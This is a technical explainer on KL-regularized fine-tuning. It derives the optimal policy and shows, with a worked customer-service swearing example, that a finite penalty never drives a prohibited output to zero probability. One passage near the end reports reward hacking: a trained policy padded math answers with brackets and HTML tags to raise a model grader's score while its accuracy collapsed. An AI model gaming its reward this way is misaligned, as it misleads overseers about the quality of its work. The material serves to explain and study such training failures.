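# Why KL-regularized fine-tuning leaves nonzero probability on penalized outputs

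## The training objective and the claim to be tested

KL-regularized fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its initial training. A developer chooses a reward, which scores the model's outputs, and trains the model to increase its average reward. A second term in the objective penalizes differences from the model as it was before fine-tuning. This term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The method became widespread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's judgements of a model's answers.

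Developers use the same method to suppress outputs, for example by giving insults a low reward so that training makes them rarer. At the exact optimum, however, a finite penalty reduces an output's probability by a finite factor, so any output that was possible before training remains possible. Whether this describes real models depends on how close training comes to that optimum and on how text is sampled from the trained model.

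### Language models as policies

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any stretch of text it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A program writes text by drawing one token from those probabilities, appending it and repeating the step, so the probability of a whole output is a product. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output and $y_t$ its $t$-th token, then

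$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) starts from this product. Its model was a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and in one group of tasks the model continued a passage by 24 tokens. There are more than $10^{112}$ possible outputs of that length, each with its own probability.

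In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Fine-tuning treats the language model as a policy whose action is the output, so "the policy", written $\pi$, means the model in training. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model that training starts from and that the KL term keeps the policy close to. Its weights stay fixed during training. According to *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), the reference is usually a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The support of either distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives probability above zero. In the strictest sense, fine-tuning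 has eliminated an output if the output is no longer in the policy's support.

The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for an output. It can come from an ordinary program, such as one that runs tests on generated code, or from a second neural network. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, trained a network to predict which summary a person would choose, and used the network's output as the reward for a whole summary. A developer who wants to prohibit certain outputs can subtract a penalty $P$ from the reward of each one.

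A shop's AI assistant receives a particular message about a late parcel, and the developer prohibits any reply containing a swear word. Let $A$ be the set of prohibited replies to this prompt, and let $p_0=0.01$ be their total probability under the reference model. Every permitted reply earns a reward of 0 and every prohibited reply earns $-P$. Real rewards also distinguish among permitted replies, but ignoring those differences reduces the question to one number, the probability of $A$. The choice of 0 as the baseline does not affect how policies compare, because adding the same constant to every reply's reward raises every policy's average by the same amount. Comparison data could not determine the baseline either. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that human preferences between pairs of answers determine a reward only up to such a constant for each prompt.

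### The KL divergence and the objective

With the prompt held fixed, $\pi(y)$ can stand for $\pi(y\mid x)$, and the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Lambert points out that it is not formally a distance, though people often call it one. For example, swapping the two distributions can change its value.

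The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters because the sum weights each output by its probability under the policy. If the policy gives positive probability to an output that has zero probability under the reference model, the divergence is infinite. If the policy gives zero probability to an output that the reference model allows, that output contributes nothing to the sum. The KL term therefore keeps the policy's support within the reference model's, but does not impose an infinite penalty for shrinking it.

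In the parcel example, the policy can make the prohibited replies rarer, or remove them, with only a small divergence. Suppose the policy lowers the probability of $A$ from 0.01 to 0.001 without changing the relative frequencies of the replies inside $A$ or of those outside it. The divergence is $0.001\log(0.001/0.01)+0.999\log(0.999/0.99)$, about 0.0067 nats. If the policy instead removes the prohibited replies altogether, the divergence is $\log(1/0.99)$, about 0.01005 nats.

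Fine-tuning sets this cost against the reward. The objective is to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The KL coefficient $\beta$ is a positive number that works as an exchange rate, or, in Zhao's description, prices movement away from the reference distribution. In the parcel example $\beta=0.1$, so a policy that lies one nat from the reference model has to earn at least 0.1 more in average reward to come out ahead of it. A smaller $\beta$ lets the reward change the model more. Training programs do not add up the KL sum over every possible output. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, subtracted $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each summary that the policy produced, and the average of that quantity over the policy's own outputs is exactly the KL term.

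With a penalty of $P=1$, three candidate policies for the parcel prompt score as follows.

| Probability of a prohibited reply | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the reference model) | −0.01 | 0 | −0.0100 |
| 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.0067 | −0.0017 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01005 | −0.0010 |

Complete removal has the best score of the three but is not the optimum, because some policy with a positive probability of swearing, well below 0.001, scores higher. The difference is too small to show at this precision.

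### Where the KL term came from

Without the KL term, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on a few texts that tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward. Learned rewards are far from perfect, which is a second reason for the term. Stiennon and colleagues wanted it to keep the policy from settling on a single kind of output, and to keep its summaries similar to those used to train the reward network, because the network's scores are unreliable on other kinds of text. Lambert describes over-optimized models producing repeated text, sudden switches of language, and strings of special characters. The policy's outputs can also become less varied quickly. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write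 database queries, reports a run without the KL term in which entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps.

KL-regularized fine-tuning draws on KL control, a branch of control theory that took shape around 2007 and studies agents that maximize a reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied KL control to pretrained sequence models, using a network trained to continue melodies as the prior and rules of music theory as the source of reward. Ziegler and colleagues later used GPT-2 as the prior and learned the reward from human choices. Stiennon and colleagues then applied the method to summarization with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and OpenAI's InstructGPT extended it to general instructions in 2022.

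Lambert reports that a KL penalty against a reference model remains the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026. However, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several 2025 projects in reinforcement learning for language models that performed better without the penalty ($\beta=0$). The argument below does not cover such runs because it uses a formula that divides by $\beta$.

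### The argument

The claim that a penalized output never quite disappears can be set out in three premises and a conclusion.

1. Training reaches the optimum of the KL-regularized objective.
2. The reference model gives the prohibited output positive probability.
3. The penalty is finite.

Therefore the output keeps positive probability after fine-tuning.

The exact solution of the objective multiplies each output's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales the results so that they add to one. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) treats this solution as well known and traces it to Brian Ziebart's 2010 work on maximum entropy. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so if $r/\beta$ is finite and the reference probability is positive, even a penalized output keeps a nonzero probability.

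Real systems violate the premise about training most plainly. Nobody can enumerate $10^{112}$ outputs, so developers rely on algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which draws batches of outputs and adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make the better-scoring ones more likely. Zhao therefore presents the exact solution as an idealization that explains the form of the objective. Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, although the objective has a single optimum for a given reward. Some of the spread may have come from differences between the learned rewards. A network also uses one set of weights for all prompts, so training cannot adjust its distribution for the parcel message without affecting its answers to other prompts.

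If training stops away from the optimum, this argument no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. The model may swear more or less often than the formula predicts. Whether it could reach a probability of exactly zero then depends on how the network computes probabilities.

The evidence is better for the premise about the reference model. Zhao observes that neural language models usually give every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability because they compute these probabilities with a softmax function. The product of these probabilities over a whole text can still be extremely small. A particular 100-token reply in which each token has probability 0.1 has a probability of $10^{-100}$, and no one will ever see it by chance. The parcel example therefore uses the prohibited set instead of a single reply. Swear words fit into an enormous number of replies,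 and the probabilities of those replies add up to 0.01.

Whether a penalty is finite is partly the developer's choice. A reward network outputs a finite number, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's outputs, which keeps typical differences between outputs to a few units. A developer can add a much larger penalty by hand, but a large penalty is still not a prohibition. Korbak and colleagues describe a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. Its target distribution gives zero probability to every text containing a curse and leaves the other texts in their original proportions. The KL-regularized objective would produce that distribution only if the reward for a curse were minus infinity. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, makes a related point about control systems in an exercise on why a large negative reward for a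 collision is not the same as a safety constraint. Any finite penalty is traded off against other terms in the objective, whereas a constraint rules the option out.

### What "never" can mean

A developer who says that a model never swears could have any of three facts in mind.

The strictest claim is that swearing has probability zero under the model, so every prohibited reply lies outside the support of its distribution. The conclusion of the numbered argument is only that this claim is false.

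Swearing could also have probability zero in the distribution from which the deployed program draws. Programs often alter the model's probabilities before they draw a token. Stiennon and colleagues did so in their final human evaluations by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which means that the program always takes the most probable next token. Only one summary could then appear for each post, although the model's own distribution still gave many others positive probability. Methods that discard only the improbable tokens also give some outputs probability zero, but fewer of them.

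Or the developer might mean that swearing is too rare to occur in practice, which depends on both its probability and the number of replies the system produces. If each reply is an independent draw with probability $p$ of swearing, the chance of at least one such reply among $N$ is $1-(1-p)^N$. At the reference model's 0.01, that chance is 63 percent for a hundred replies to the parcel message. If fine-tuning reduced $p$ to one in a billion, the chance over a million replies would be about 0.1 percent, which most shops would accept as never. A service that sent ten billion replies with the same $p$ should expect about ten to contain a swear word.

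## Deriving the optimal policy

The objective $J$ is an average over prompts. If the policy's distribution for one prompt can vary independently of its distribution for every other, the best policy overall is the one that scores best on each prompt separately. It is therefore enough to fix a single prompt, such as the message about the late parcel, and drop $x$ from the notation. A limit on the length of replies makes the set of possible outputs finite. The sums can also omit any output with zero probability under the reference model, since the KL term rules it out. The problem is then to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$, none of them negative and with a sum of one, that maximize

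$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

### With a Lagrange multiplier

If the probabilities did not have to add to one, setting each derivative of $J$ to zero would solve the problem. A Lagrange multiplier takes care of the constraint. It is an extra unknown, $\lambda$, that multiplies the amount by which the probabilities miss a sum of one. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, writes the combined function as

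$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\lambda\Big(1-\sum_y\pi(y)\Big).$$

For a fixed positive number $c$, the derivative of $t\log(t/c)$ is $\log(t/c)+1$. Differentiating with respect to the probability of one output therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi(y)}=r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)-\lambda.$$

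Setting this to zero and solving for the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-1-\frac{\lambda}{\beta},$$

and exponentiating both sides gives

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\,e^{-1-\lambda/\beta}.$$

The last factor is the same for every output. Since the probabilities add to one, it must equal $1/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of everything else on the right-hand side. The solution is

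$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

At the optimum, the multiplier $\lambda$ is the rate at which the objective would rise if an output received slightly more probability. This rate is the same for all outputs, because otherwise moving a little probability from an output with a low rate to one with a high rate would increase the objective.

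Two outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference model. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) use this property to compare training methods in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. In the parcel example, the optimal policy therefore preserves the relative frequencies within the permitted replies and within the prohibited ones, so $\pi(A)$ alone is enough to describe the change from the reference model.

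A point where the derivatives vanish is only a candidate for the maximum. Fan completes the proof by noting that the objective is strictly concave, because the reward term is linear in $\pi$ and the entropy $-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ is strictly concave, so a stationary point is the only maximum. The calculation also ignored the constraint that probabilities be nonnegative. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which treats a wider family of divergences, gives each nonnegativity constraint its own multiplier, which can be nonzero only where the probability is zero. Every probability in $\pi^*$ is positive, so these multipliers are all zero and $\pi^*$ is still the solution.

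### By rewriting the objective

A second derivation needs no calculus. Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

For any policy $\pi$ at all, substituting this into the objective gives

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi)&=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]\\
&=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]\\
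&=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\\
&=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).
\end{aligned}$$

The terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and $\beta\log Z$ comes out of the sum because the probabilities add to one. The first term in the last line does not depend on the policy, so maximizing $J$ means minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

That divergence is never negative, by a result called Gibbs' inequality. The proof uses the fact that $\log t\le t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$. With $t=\pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$, and with sums over the outputs that $\pi$ can produce,

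$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\le\sum_{y}\big(\pi^*(y)-\pi(y)\big)\le 0.$$

Equality requires $\pi(y)=\pi^*(y)$ for every output. The largest possible score is thus $\beta\log Z$, and only $\pi^*$ reaches it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, derives the optimum this way. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it from a more general identity and says the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered an earlier result by control theorists, including Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Physicists call this distribution the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with $\beta$ as the temperature.

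The rewritten objective also gives the exact loss from using any other policy:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

In the parcel example, with $P=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy swears with probability about $4.6\times10^{-7}$. The reference model falls short of the best score by about 0.0090, and the policy that swears with probability 0.001 falls short by about 0.00067. A policy that never swears but otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions falls short by only $-\beta\log(1-\pi^*(A))$, or about $4.6\times10^{-8}$.

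No developer could detect a difference that small by comparing the scores of two training runs. The theorem therefore rules out zero probability only for an exactly optimal policy, and a policy that never swears can still come extremely close to the best score.

### Why the optimum contains no zeros

A common misreading of the result is that the KL term becomes infinite when the policy drops an output, so that no finite reward could justify doing so. Complete removal in fact has a finite price. The cheapest way to remove $A$ is to set its probability to zero and divide every other probability by $1-p_0$. Each remaining output then has a ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ of $1/(1-p_0)$, and

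$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y\notin A}\pi(y)\log\frac{1}{1-p_0}=-\log(1-p_0).$$

This generalizes the 0.01005 nats in the parcel example. Even removing outputs that make up half of the reference model's probability gives a divergence of only $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. The misreading may come from swapping the arguments of the divergence, since $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ does become infinite when the policy gives zero probability to an output the reference model can produce.

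Zero is ruled out by the slope of the KL divergence. Each term contains a function of the form $t\log t$. As $t$ approaches zero from above, the value of this function approaches zero, but its slope, $\log t+1$, falls without limit. If $q$ is the policy's probability of swearing and the relative frequencies inside and outside $A$ stay fixed, the objective is

$$J(q)=-Pq-\beta\Big[q\log\frac{q}{p_0}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}\Big],$$

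and its slope is

$$J'(q)=-P+\beta\log\frac{p_0\,(1-q)}{(1-p_0)\,q}.$$

The penalty contributes the constant $-P$. The logarithm grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so it outweighs any finite penalty once $q$ is small enough. Below that value of $q$, giving $A$ a little more probability raises the objective.

Suppose a developer starts from the policy that never swears and restores a small probability of swearing. The average reward falls by $P$ times that probability, and the weighted divergence $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ also falls.

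| Probability restored to $A$ | Fall in average reward | Fall in $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | $1.00\times10^{-5}$ | $0.79\times10^{-5}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $1.00\times10^{-6}$ | $1.02\times10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{-7}$ | $1.00\times10^{-7}$ | $1.25\times10^{-7}$ |
| $10^{-8}$ | $1.00\times10^{-8}$ | $1.48\times10^{-8}$ |

Restoring a probability of $10^{-5}$ lowers the score because the lost reward exceeds the KL saving. At $10^{-6}$, the saving is slightly larger than the loss. Each tenfold reduction in the restored probability adds about 0.23 to the saving per unit of probability, while the loss per unit stays at 1. The two are equal at about $1.2\times10^{-6}$, and every positive probability below that scores better than complete removal. With a penalty of 10 instead of 1, this holds only below about $10^{-45}$.

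*A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves more generally that the optimal policy gives every action positive probability if the slope of the regularization term is infinite at zero. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) similarly proves that, for divergences from a reference model, exact zeros can appear only when the slope at zero is finite.

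*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average reward with the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and keeps the KL term. The optimal policy is still the reference probability times the exponential of a reward, but a value that depends on the prompt replaces the fixed $\beta$.

The KL term also keeps the policy's support within the reference model's. With finite rewards, the optimal policy therefore has exactly the same support as the reference model, so training to the optimum cannot change which outputs are possible.

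Repeating the procedure still leaves nonzero probability on penalized outputs. Some training programs periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows that $T$ such rounds, each carried to its exact optimum, have the same effect as one round with coefficient $\beta/T$. In the parcel example, each round multiplies the odds of swearing by $e^{-10}$, so no finite number of rounds reduces those odds to zero.

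### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial probability of each possibility (the prior) by how well that possibility predicts the evidence, then rescales the results to add to one. They treat the reference model as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the updated distribution, or posterior.

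Suppose the reference model drafts replies to the parcel message, and an inspector approves every permitted reply and approves each prohibited one with probability $e^{-10}$, about one in 22,000. The approved replies then follow $\pi^*$ exactly, and $Z$ is the fraction of drafts that the inspector approves, about 0.99. The odds of a swear word are 1 to 99 before inspection and about 1 to 2.2 million among approved replies.

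For $\exp(r/\beta)$ to be a probability of approval, no reward can be above zero, so Korbak and colleagues let rewards range from minus infinity to zero. This is a mild restriction, since subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged. To remove swearing completely, every reply that contains it must have zero probability of approval, which requires a reward of minus infinity. Any finite reward leaves a reply with positive probability if the prior gave it one.

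The optimality gap also has a Bayesian counterpart. Statisticians often approximate a posterior with the distribution that maximizes the evidence lower bound, which falls short of the log probability of the evidence by exactly the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior. Dividing $J(\pi)$ by $\beta$ gives such a bound, with $\log Z$ as the log probability of the evidence, so KL-regularized fine-tuning is a form of approximate Bayesian inference.

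The inspector's approval is a formal device, though. The developer sets the strength of the evidence by choosing $P$ and $\beta$, and it need not correspond to anything in the world. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian view does not yet explain why earlier experiments found that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The view identifies the distribution at which training should end, which is enough to show where zeros can come from, but it does not describe how the policy gets there.

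### Conditions and practical algorithms

The coefficient $\beta$ must be positive and finite. According to Zhao, the optimal policy approaches the reference model as $\beta$ grows, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, it concentrates on the highest-reward outputs the reference model can produce. Swearing keeps a nonzero probability at every positive $\beta$ and disappears only as $\beta$ approaches zero. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula, so shrinking $\beta$ has the same effect on the optimum as scaling up all the rewards.

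The rewards must be finite too. If replies can have any length, there are infinitely many of them, and the sum $Z$ must also be finite. Dymetman notes that $Z$ is always finite when the rewards have an upper bound. Subtracting a penalty leaves the rewards bounded above.

Both derivations optimize over every possible probability distribution for the prompt. A neural network can represent only some of these, and $\pi^*$ may not be among them. By the rewritten objective, the best distribution the network can represent is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. But this divergence, like the one from the reference model, stays finite when the policy gives an output zero probability. If the network could represent distributions without swearing, one of them could therefore be the best available. The theorem alone doesn't rule this out, so whether swearing keeps nonzero probability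 depends on how the network produces its probabilities.

In practice, developers use algorithms that optimize approximations of the objective. Fan describes PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several sampled answers to the same prompt, as optimizing surrogates for it, and does not claim that such methods reach the exact optimum. Matrenok and colleagues class these two among algorithms that estimate the gradient of the objective, the direction in which small changes to the weights raise it fastest. A second class, which includes direct preference optimization, fits the network to the formula for $\pi^*$.

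Zhang and Zhang developed another method that starts from the optimum. The quantity $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ equals $\beta\log Z$ for every output. In the parcel example it is about $-0.001005$ for both permitted and prohibited replies, because the rarity of a prohibited reply exactly offsets its penalty. Their algorithm computes this quantity for several sampled replies to a prompt and adjusts the network to reduce the differences. If none of the sampled replies is prohibited, the comparison gives no direct information about how rare prohibited replies should be.

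Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that developers rarely train models to convergence, but their small experiment with 100 possible actions still produced behaviour that fits the formula. The starting policy slightly favoured one of two equally rewarded groups of actions, and GRPO kept both groups in use at every positive $\beta$ they tried. This supports the prediction that outputs with equal rewards all keep some probability. It is weaker evidence about penalized outputs, because the experiment measured coverage of the rewarded groups rather than the probability left on the other actions.

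## What a finite penalty does to a prohibited output

Under the optimal policy for the parcel example, the prohibited replies have a total probability of $p_0e^{-P/\beta}/Z$ and the permitted ones $(1-p_0)/Z$. Dividing one total by the other cancels the normalizer and leaves the odds of a violation:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{1-\pi^*(A)}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{-P/\beta}.$$

A penalty of $P$ multiplies the odds of a prohibited reply by $e^{-P/\beta}$, whatever those odds were before. Matrenok and colleagues derive the same relation for tasks that a model either passes or fails. Their result is the case $P=1$ if a permitted reply counts as a pass worth 1 and a prohibited reply counts as a failure worth 0.

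### The formula in numbers

With $p_0=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the odds formula gives these residual probabilities.

| Penalty $P$ | Factor on the odds | Residual probability | Objective lost by complete removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $6.7\times10^{-3}$ | $6.8\times10^{-5}$ | $6.8\times10^{-6}$ |
| 1 | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | $4.6\times10^{-7}$ | $4.6\times10^{-8}$ |
| 2.3 | $1.0\times10^{-10}$ | $1.0\times10^{-12}$ | $1.0\times10^{-13}$ |
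| 5 | $1.9\times10^{-22}$ | $1.9\times10^{-24}$ | $1.9\times10^{-25}$ |

Raising the penalty tenfold, from 0.5 to 5, reduces the residual probability by more than nineteen orders of magnitude. At $10^{10}$ replies a day, the policy in the last row would swear about once every 140 billion years.

The last column extends the earlier comparison with complete removal to other penalties. In terms of $p_0$ and $P$, the difference in the objective is

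$$\beta\log\Big(1+\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}e^{-P/\beta}\Big)\approx\frac{\beta\,p_0\,e^{-P/\beta}}{1-p_0}.$$

It shrinks in step with the residual probability, so a larger penalty makes the optimum ever harder to tell apart from complete removal.

A model can give every output a nonzero probability and still collapse onto a few of them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats the absence of zeros as an advantage and concludes that it prevents this collapse. The probability of $1.9\times10^{-24}$ in the table is positive, but it is too small to add variety to the outputs anyone will read.

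Solving the odds formula for the penalty gives the amount needed to reach a target probability $q$:

$$P=\beta\log\frac{p_0\,(1-q)}{(1-p_0)\,q}.$$

In the parcel example, a penalty of 0.92 reduces the rate to one swear word in a million replies, and a penalty of 1.61 reduces it to one in a billion. Each further tenfold reduction requires increasing the penalty by about $\beta\log 10$, or 0.23.

These figures apply when every reply counts towards the average reward. The same penalty has far less effect under the objective from Matrenok and colleagues that requires only one success in $k$ attempts. For two attempts, their equation gives the parcel assistant a residual probability of about 0.0085, barely below the original 0.01, because a swear word in one attempt barely lowers the objective when the other attempt will very probably be acceptable.

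### The size of the coefficient in practice

The effect of a penalty of 1 depends on the developer's choice of $\beta$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the more general point that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the regularizer jointly define the target distribution of training.

As an example of the coefficients researchers use, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tried values from 0.03 to 0.15 when training models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to follow general instructions, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A coefficient of 0.1 worked best for their 1.5-billion-parameter model. Between 0.03 and 0.15, the same penalty has very different effects on the parcel assistant.

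| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Residual probability at $P=1$ |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | $3.4\times10^{-17}$ |
| 0.05 | $2.1\times10^{-11}$ |
| 0.1 | $4.6\times10^{-7}$ |
| 0.15 | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ |

A fivefold change in $\beta$ changes the residual probability by more than eleven orders of magnitude. A developer who chooses $\beta$ for general answer quality, as these researchers did, also determines how strongly every penalty acts.

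Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL term when training with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

Their results also show how far a trained model can be from the formula's prediction. In one experiment, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with $\beta=0.05$. A correct answer earned a reward of 2, and the format of the reply earned separate rewards. Among replies with the same format score, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$. It would almost never fail a problem that the reference model had even a one-in-a-billion chance of solving. The trained model solved 44 percent of the test problems, up from 3 percent. Part of the gap may come from differences between training and test problems, but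 clearly no one can calculate a real model's failure rate from these coefficients.

Ackermann and colleagues used larger coefficients, from 0.2 to 0.5, in runs that periodically reset the reference model. Their analysis is consistent with Zhang and Zhang's result that $k$ rounds act like a single round with coefficient $\beta/k$. For the parcel assistant with $P=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, one round leaves a residual probability of $3.6\times10^{-4}$. Five rounds leave $5.8\times10^{-10}$, the same as a single round with $\beta=0.06$.

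An experiment on summarization compared these two coefficients. After enough resets for the two methods to be equivalent in theory, both reached a similar score from the reward network used in training. A separate network, which stood in for true human preferences, gave the model with resets a significantly higher score. Identical policies would have received the same score from this network, so the two methods produced different policies. Dividing $\beta$ by the number of resets therefore predicts the training reward reasonably well but doesn't identify the policy that training produces.

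### When a penalized output becomes more likely

The odds formula assumes that prohibited replies have nothing in their favour. Real rewards also depend on qualities such as helpfulness, and a reply can earn more for those than it loses to the penalty. Let $r(y)$ be the net reward, after any penalty. A lemma by Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, writes the optimum as

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\beta\log Z}{\beta}\right).$$

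An output becomes less likely only if its net reward is below $\beta\log Z$. Above that threshold it becomes more likely, even if the developer has penalized it.

Zhang also shows where the threshold lies relative to the average reward:

$$\beta\log Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(y)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The divergence is positive unless all rewards are equal, so the threshold is higher than the reference model's average reward. An output with average reward therefore loses probability.

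Suppose a tenth of the parcel assistant's prohibited replies, or 0.1 percent of all its replies, are funny. Before the penalty, the reward network gives these replies 1.5 and all others 0. With $P=1$, the funny replies have a net reward of 0.5, far above the threshold of about 0.013, so their probability rises from 0.1 percent to 13 percent. The assistant swears thirteen times as often as the reference model, even though the developer penalized every reply containing a swear word.

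A penalty of about 1.5 would keep the funny replies at their original frequency, and a penalty of about 2.9 would reduce them to one in a billion. More generally, if every prohibited reply has a reward of at most $M$ before the penalty $P$, and every permitted reply has a reward of at least $m$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a violation by at most $e^{-(P-M+m)/\beta}$. A penalty larger than $M-m$ therefore always reduces those odds.

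A developer may not know how highly a learned reward can score a bad output. In another of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a language model with access to the correct answers graded solutions to mathematics problems. One policy trained without regularization still learned to raise its grade by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags. The accuracy of a larger policy trained in the same way fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. The experiment did not penalize the brackets and tags, and a penalty would have had to outweigh whatever the grader awarded for them.

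### Proportions inside the prohibited set

A uniform penalty changes how often the policy violates the rule and has no effect on which violations it chooses. To prove this, write the net reward of a prohibited reply as $r_0(y)-P$, where $r_0$ is its reward before the penalty. For any two replies $y$ and $y'$ in $A$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r_0(y)-P)/\beta}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{(r_0(y')-P)/\beta}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\,e^{(r_0(y)-r_0(y'))/\beta}.$$

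The factor $e^{-P/\beta}$ cancels, so the replies in $A$ have the same relative probabilities as they would after training with no penalty. In the original parcel example, those are the reference model's relative probabilities.

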